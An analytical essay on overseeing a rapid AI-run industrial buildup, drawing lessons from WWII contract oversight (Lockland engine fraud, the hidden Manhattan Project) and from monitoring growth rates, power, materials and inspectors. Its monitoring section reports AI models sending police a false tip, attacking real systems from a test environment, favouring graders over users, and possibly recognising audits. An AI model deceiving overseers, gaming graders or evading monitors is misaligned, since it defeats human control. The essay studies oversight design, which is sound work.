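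The government also checked what contractors spent and earned. Bokel and Clark point out that the usual contract repaid a firm's costs, which led to more government auditing. From April 1942, according to Boyd's *Administrative Machinery and Procedures for Renegotiation*, a new law let the War and Navy secretaries and the head of the Maritime Commission reopen a contractor's prices and demand lower ones if they thought its profits were excessive.

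Time reported that in one year the War Department's review board examined 1,658 companies with $18.5 billion of contracts and found excess profits at two-thirds of them. The board recovered $1.866 billion, about 10 per cent of the contracts' value, mostly by lowering the price of future deliveries. Its chairman attributed the profits partly to efficient labour and better supplies of materials. These profit reviews could not establish whether an engine worked.

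### The Truman Committee and the Lockland engines

The Senate created a committee under Harry Truman in March 1941 to investigate defence contracts. It started with seven members and $15,000. Truman asked radio listeners to report irregularities, and thousands wrote in, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. The committee looked first at army camps, one of which had cost more than ten times its estimate. The Levin Center reports an estimate that the committee's advice on managing such projects saved $250 million.

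In January 1943 Army inspectors at an engine plant in Lockland, Ohio, complained to the committee that the company was delivering faulty engines. The plant, owned by Curtiss-Wright's subsidiary Wright Aeronautical, had an "A" rating from the Army Air Forces (AAF), which made the company mainly responsible for inspecting its own work while a small Army staff did spot checks. Air Technical Service Command's *Case History of R-2600 Engine Project Lockland Investigation* (1945) explains that the plant had earned the rating under a very capable chief inspector. The inspector left soon afterwards, but the AAF did not withdraw the rating.

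The committee passed the complaints to the company and the AAF, which found little wrong. The committee then took 1,300 pages of testimony and concluded that the company had falsified tests, destroyed records and forged inspection reports. It also found that inspectors who refused faulty material had lost their posts at the plant. Some Army officials regarded writing to politicians about such problems as "insubordination".

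The AAF's own investigation, under William Knudsen, found careless inspection but did not confirm that many defective engines had left the plant. The company denied knowingly selling any. On 22 April, about three months after the complaints, the AAF lowered the plant's rating to B.

Stricter inspection reduced output. The plant made 829 engines in May instead of the planned 1,700, and output later fell 85 per cent below its March peak, according to Time. A senior Navy officer thought this loss was out of proportion to the faults. The AAF eventually traced engines from the months before the hearings and found that they had averaged 669 flying hours and performed satisfactorily.

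We can't tell from that average how dangerous the engines were. The AAF had ordered inspections of three months' worth of engines, which may have caught some faults before they caused harm, and the Levin Center writes that defective Curtiss-Wright engines killed student pilots. The case is stronger evidence about how people discovered the problem. People who had handled the engines gave the warning. Output was at its highest in March, so anyone watching only the monthly totals would have thought the plant was doing well.

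### A project hidden from Congress

The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, shows how much could escape the same system. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the project had cost $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people by February 1945. He wrote that the money had come from funds for the Army's engineers and for "Expediting Production". In 1944 congressional leaders hid another $800 million under "Expediting Production". Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what it was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

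The War Department refused to let the Truman Committee visit the project's site in Washington state. In February 1945 Patterson asked a House subcommittee for more money in a closed session and declined to answer several of its questions, and the subcommittee did not object.

The project was too big to hide completely. Members of Congress heard about it from constituents, who passed on rumours of waste and expensive housing. Aftergood (2014) reports that officials opened more than 1,500 investigations into leaks. When Congressman Albert Engel threatened to demand an inquiry unless he learned more, Patterson proposed showing him how much had been spent on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Those figures could have been accurate and still given Engel no idea that the project was making a bomb.

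Outsiders might similarly notice a huge AI-run site without knowing what it made. At Lockland and in the Manhattan Project, information reached Congress through people who worked at the sites or knew about them. A fully automated factory would have fewer such sources because it would have no workers.

### Why the overseen party's reports mislead

In the last quarter of 1943, government agencies asked for 27.5 per cent more carbon steel than the WPB thought mills would supply. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the agencies exaggerated their needs partly because they expected the WPB to cut their requests.

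The War Production Board granted about 85 per cent of what agencies requested, so an agency that needed 100 tons and expected a cut of that size would have to ask for about 118. Anyone who treated the requests as a measure of need would overestimate what the war programme required, and could not tell from the total which agencies had exaggerated most.

The coupons that agencies left unused were more informative. An agency had a strong incentive to inflate its request, but it gained little by handing out coupons its contractors did not need. But officials could count the unused coupons only after the WPB had divided up the steel.

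If governments allotted power or chips to AI-run factories, they could sensibly check each factory by comparing what it requested with what it used, provided the buildup did not change too much between the two.

### How much a buildup grows between reports

The growth an overseer misses depends on the delay and the doubling time:

growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Growth in a quarter | Growth in a month | Growth in a week | Time to grow by 10% |
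|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19 times | 1.06 times | 1.01 times | 50 days |
| 5 months | 1.5 times | 1.15 times | 1.03 times | 3 weeks |
| 1 month | 8 times | 2 times | 1.17 times | 4 days |
| 1 week | About 8,000 times | 20 times | 2 times | 23 hours |

The delay includes the time it takes to compile a report and act on it. If a quarterly report takes a month to prepare, officials can be four months behind. In four months, an industry that doubles every year grows by 26 per cent, and one that doubles every month grows 16-fold.

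If industry doubled about once a year, roughly the rate Binder estimates for a whole automated economy, the wartime methods would still be useful. A legislature could hold hearings based on quarterly figures, and inspectors could visit a site and write a report before the site changed so much that the report no longer described it. The Lockland complaints led to a remedy in about three months, during which such an industry would grow by about a fifth.

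Humanoid robot shipments recently doubled about every five months. To keep up with that growth, overseers would need monthly counts and inspectors stationed at the larger factories. They would also need better data, since published counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of about two, which is equivalent to about five months of growth at that rate.

If industry doubled every month, hearings and occasional inspections would come too late to control its size. Continuous measurements could keep up, but people would have to decide in advance what to do when they crossed a limit. One option is to let factories expand only while they hold a permit that expires every few days. If a report came late, the permit would lapse and growth would stop.

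Forethought suggests that microscopic machines might eventually double in number in days or weeks. People could not keep up with growth that fast by reading each report. They could set limits beforehand and test the automatic systems that enforced them, but an error in those systems could do a lot of harm before anyone understood it.

These calculations cover only the size of a buildup. A factory could also switch from delivery drones to armed ones without growing, so someone needs to check its products more often than it can change them. The American car industry took about five months to finish most of its wartime conversion, but general-purpose robots might need far less time to switch products.

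### What companies have learned from monitoring AI

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and detectives never followed it up.

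Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic published an account on 9 October, along with cases of Claude models exploiting software flaws or working around restrictions. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

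The evidence was in the log for 72 days before anyone noticed it. In that time, an industry that doubled every year would have grown by 15 per cent, and one that doubled every month would have grown about fivefold. Complete records of what an AI system does are therefore not enough, because a person or another system also has to read them soon enough.

Anthropic had also searched 481 million transcripts for tests in which models reached the open internet, and found four such models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to real systems, which they attacked. Anthropic called their behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to their assigned exercises and never tried to hide evidence. This is reassuring about those models, but it also means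 that the search tested only whether Anthropic could find actions that models had not tried to hide.

OpenAI has concentrated on stopping models quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails. OpenAI also halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Both rules suit a fast buildup because nobody has to persuade anyone else before the model stops. However, they help only after a monitor has raised an alert or a person has spotted a problem, and in the Philadelphia case neither happened for more than two months.

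Other research gives reasons to doubt good test results. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. An AI system trained to run factories using inspection results as its reward might similarly learn to satisfy inspectors instead of doing what the inspections were meant to encourage.

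Looking inside a model could help distinguish the two. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, as an aspiration. It says they will probably be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

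This evidence applies only partly to factories. The models that attacked real systems were doing cyberattack exercises, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The versions of o3 in the Apollo study had no safety training. Most of the evidence also comes from companies examining their own products, as Wright did at Lockland, although Anthropic and OpenAI have published some embarrassing results.

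The problems with unclear instructions and unread logs seem likely to carry over to factories, since neither depends on the task being digital. The 35-second halt probably carries over least well. Machines can keep running on ordinary control software after an AI model stops, and cutting off a furnace or chemical plant suddenly can be dangerous. A factory would need its own tested shutdown procedure.

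### Power, materials and site visits

Physical checks are valuable because they do not depend on an AI system's honesty. A site with a 100-megawatt power supply can run at most 100,000 robots at once if each uses 1 kilowatt. The actual number would be lower because furnaces and computers need electricity too. If robots used 0.3 kilowatts, as Todd assumes, the limit would be about 330,000. Power meters are therefore better for detecting a sudden expansion than for counting robots, and they are almost no help in determining what the robots are making.

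An overseer can use material accounts to look for undeclared production, by adding up the material that enters a site and subtracting the finished products, the scrap and any increase in stocks. Suppose a factory receives 10,000 tonnes of aluminium in a month, ships 8,800 tonnes in products, sends away 900 tonnes of scrap and adds 200 tonnes to its stocks. The remaining 100 tonnes is unexplained, and would be enough for 2,000 military drones if each used 50 kilograms of aluminium.

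But 100 tonnes is only 1 per cent of the aluminium that came in, which could easily be a measuring error. If the factory grew eightfold and the percentage error stayed the same, the error would be 800 tonnes a month, enough for 16,000 drones, so material accounts would have to become more precise as factories grew. Measuring at the gate would also become less useful if a site produced its own metal and electricity, as a more self-sufficient automated industry might.

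Inspectors who visit a site can check what meters can't, because they can open a crate and look. Good inspectors can also notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as the Army's inspectors did at Lockland. But it is hard to find enough of these inspectors. In July 1943 General Echols of the Army Air Forces wrote that every rapidly expanding aircraft plant was struggling to get adequately trained inspectors.

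An AI-managed buildup could make this much worse. If each year the number of factories doubled and the number of inspectors grew by 20 per cent, each inspector would have to cover nearly five times as many factories after three years. Factories built only for robots might also lack the walkways and lighting that an inspector needs.

Random visits would help because a factory would not know when to expect one. Inspectors would need a legal right to enter without the owner's consent and an employer that would not transfer them for reporting problems. The inspectors at Lockland did not have such an employer.

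### AI auditors

AI systems could do much of the reading that people cannot. No human staff could check 481 million transcripts, and the WPB dropped tens of thousands of monthly forms partly because they were so burdensome. An AI auditor could continuously compare every factory's power use, deliveries and output, and governments could run more copies as the buildup grew. AI monitoring can also act before harm occurs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

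Even a skilled auditor can be fooled if it reads only a factory's records. According to the Truman Committee, Wright's inspection reports were forged at the source. Overseers would therefore need their own meters and cameras, so that the AI running the factory could not produce all the evidence the auditor saw.

The auditor might also share the faults of the system it was checking, especially if both were copies of the same model. Using models from different companies would reduce this risk, though similar training could still give them similar weaknesses. Overseers could test an auditor by planting errors in the records and counting how many it caught. But this would only measure how well it found the kinds of error they had thought of, and a capable auditor might learn to recognise a test.

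False alarms would limit how much people could rely on an AI auditor. If it wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, a search of 481 million would produce about 48,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person about four years of full-time work. Other AI systems could filter the alerts first, but people would then depend on those systems for which alerts they saw.

Automatically halting a factory whenever staff could not clear an alert would solve that problem but reduce output. Lockland's output fell sharply under stricter inspection, and the Navy, which needed the engines, soon complained. A government in an arms race would face the same pressure to relax its rules each time a false alarm stopped a missile factory.
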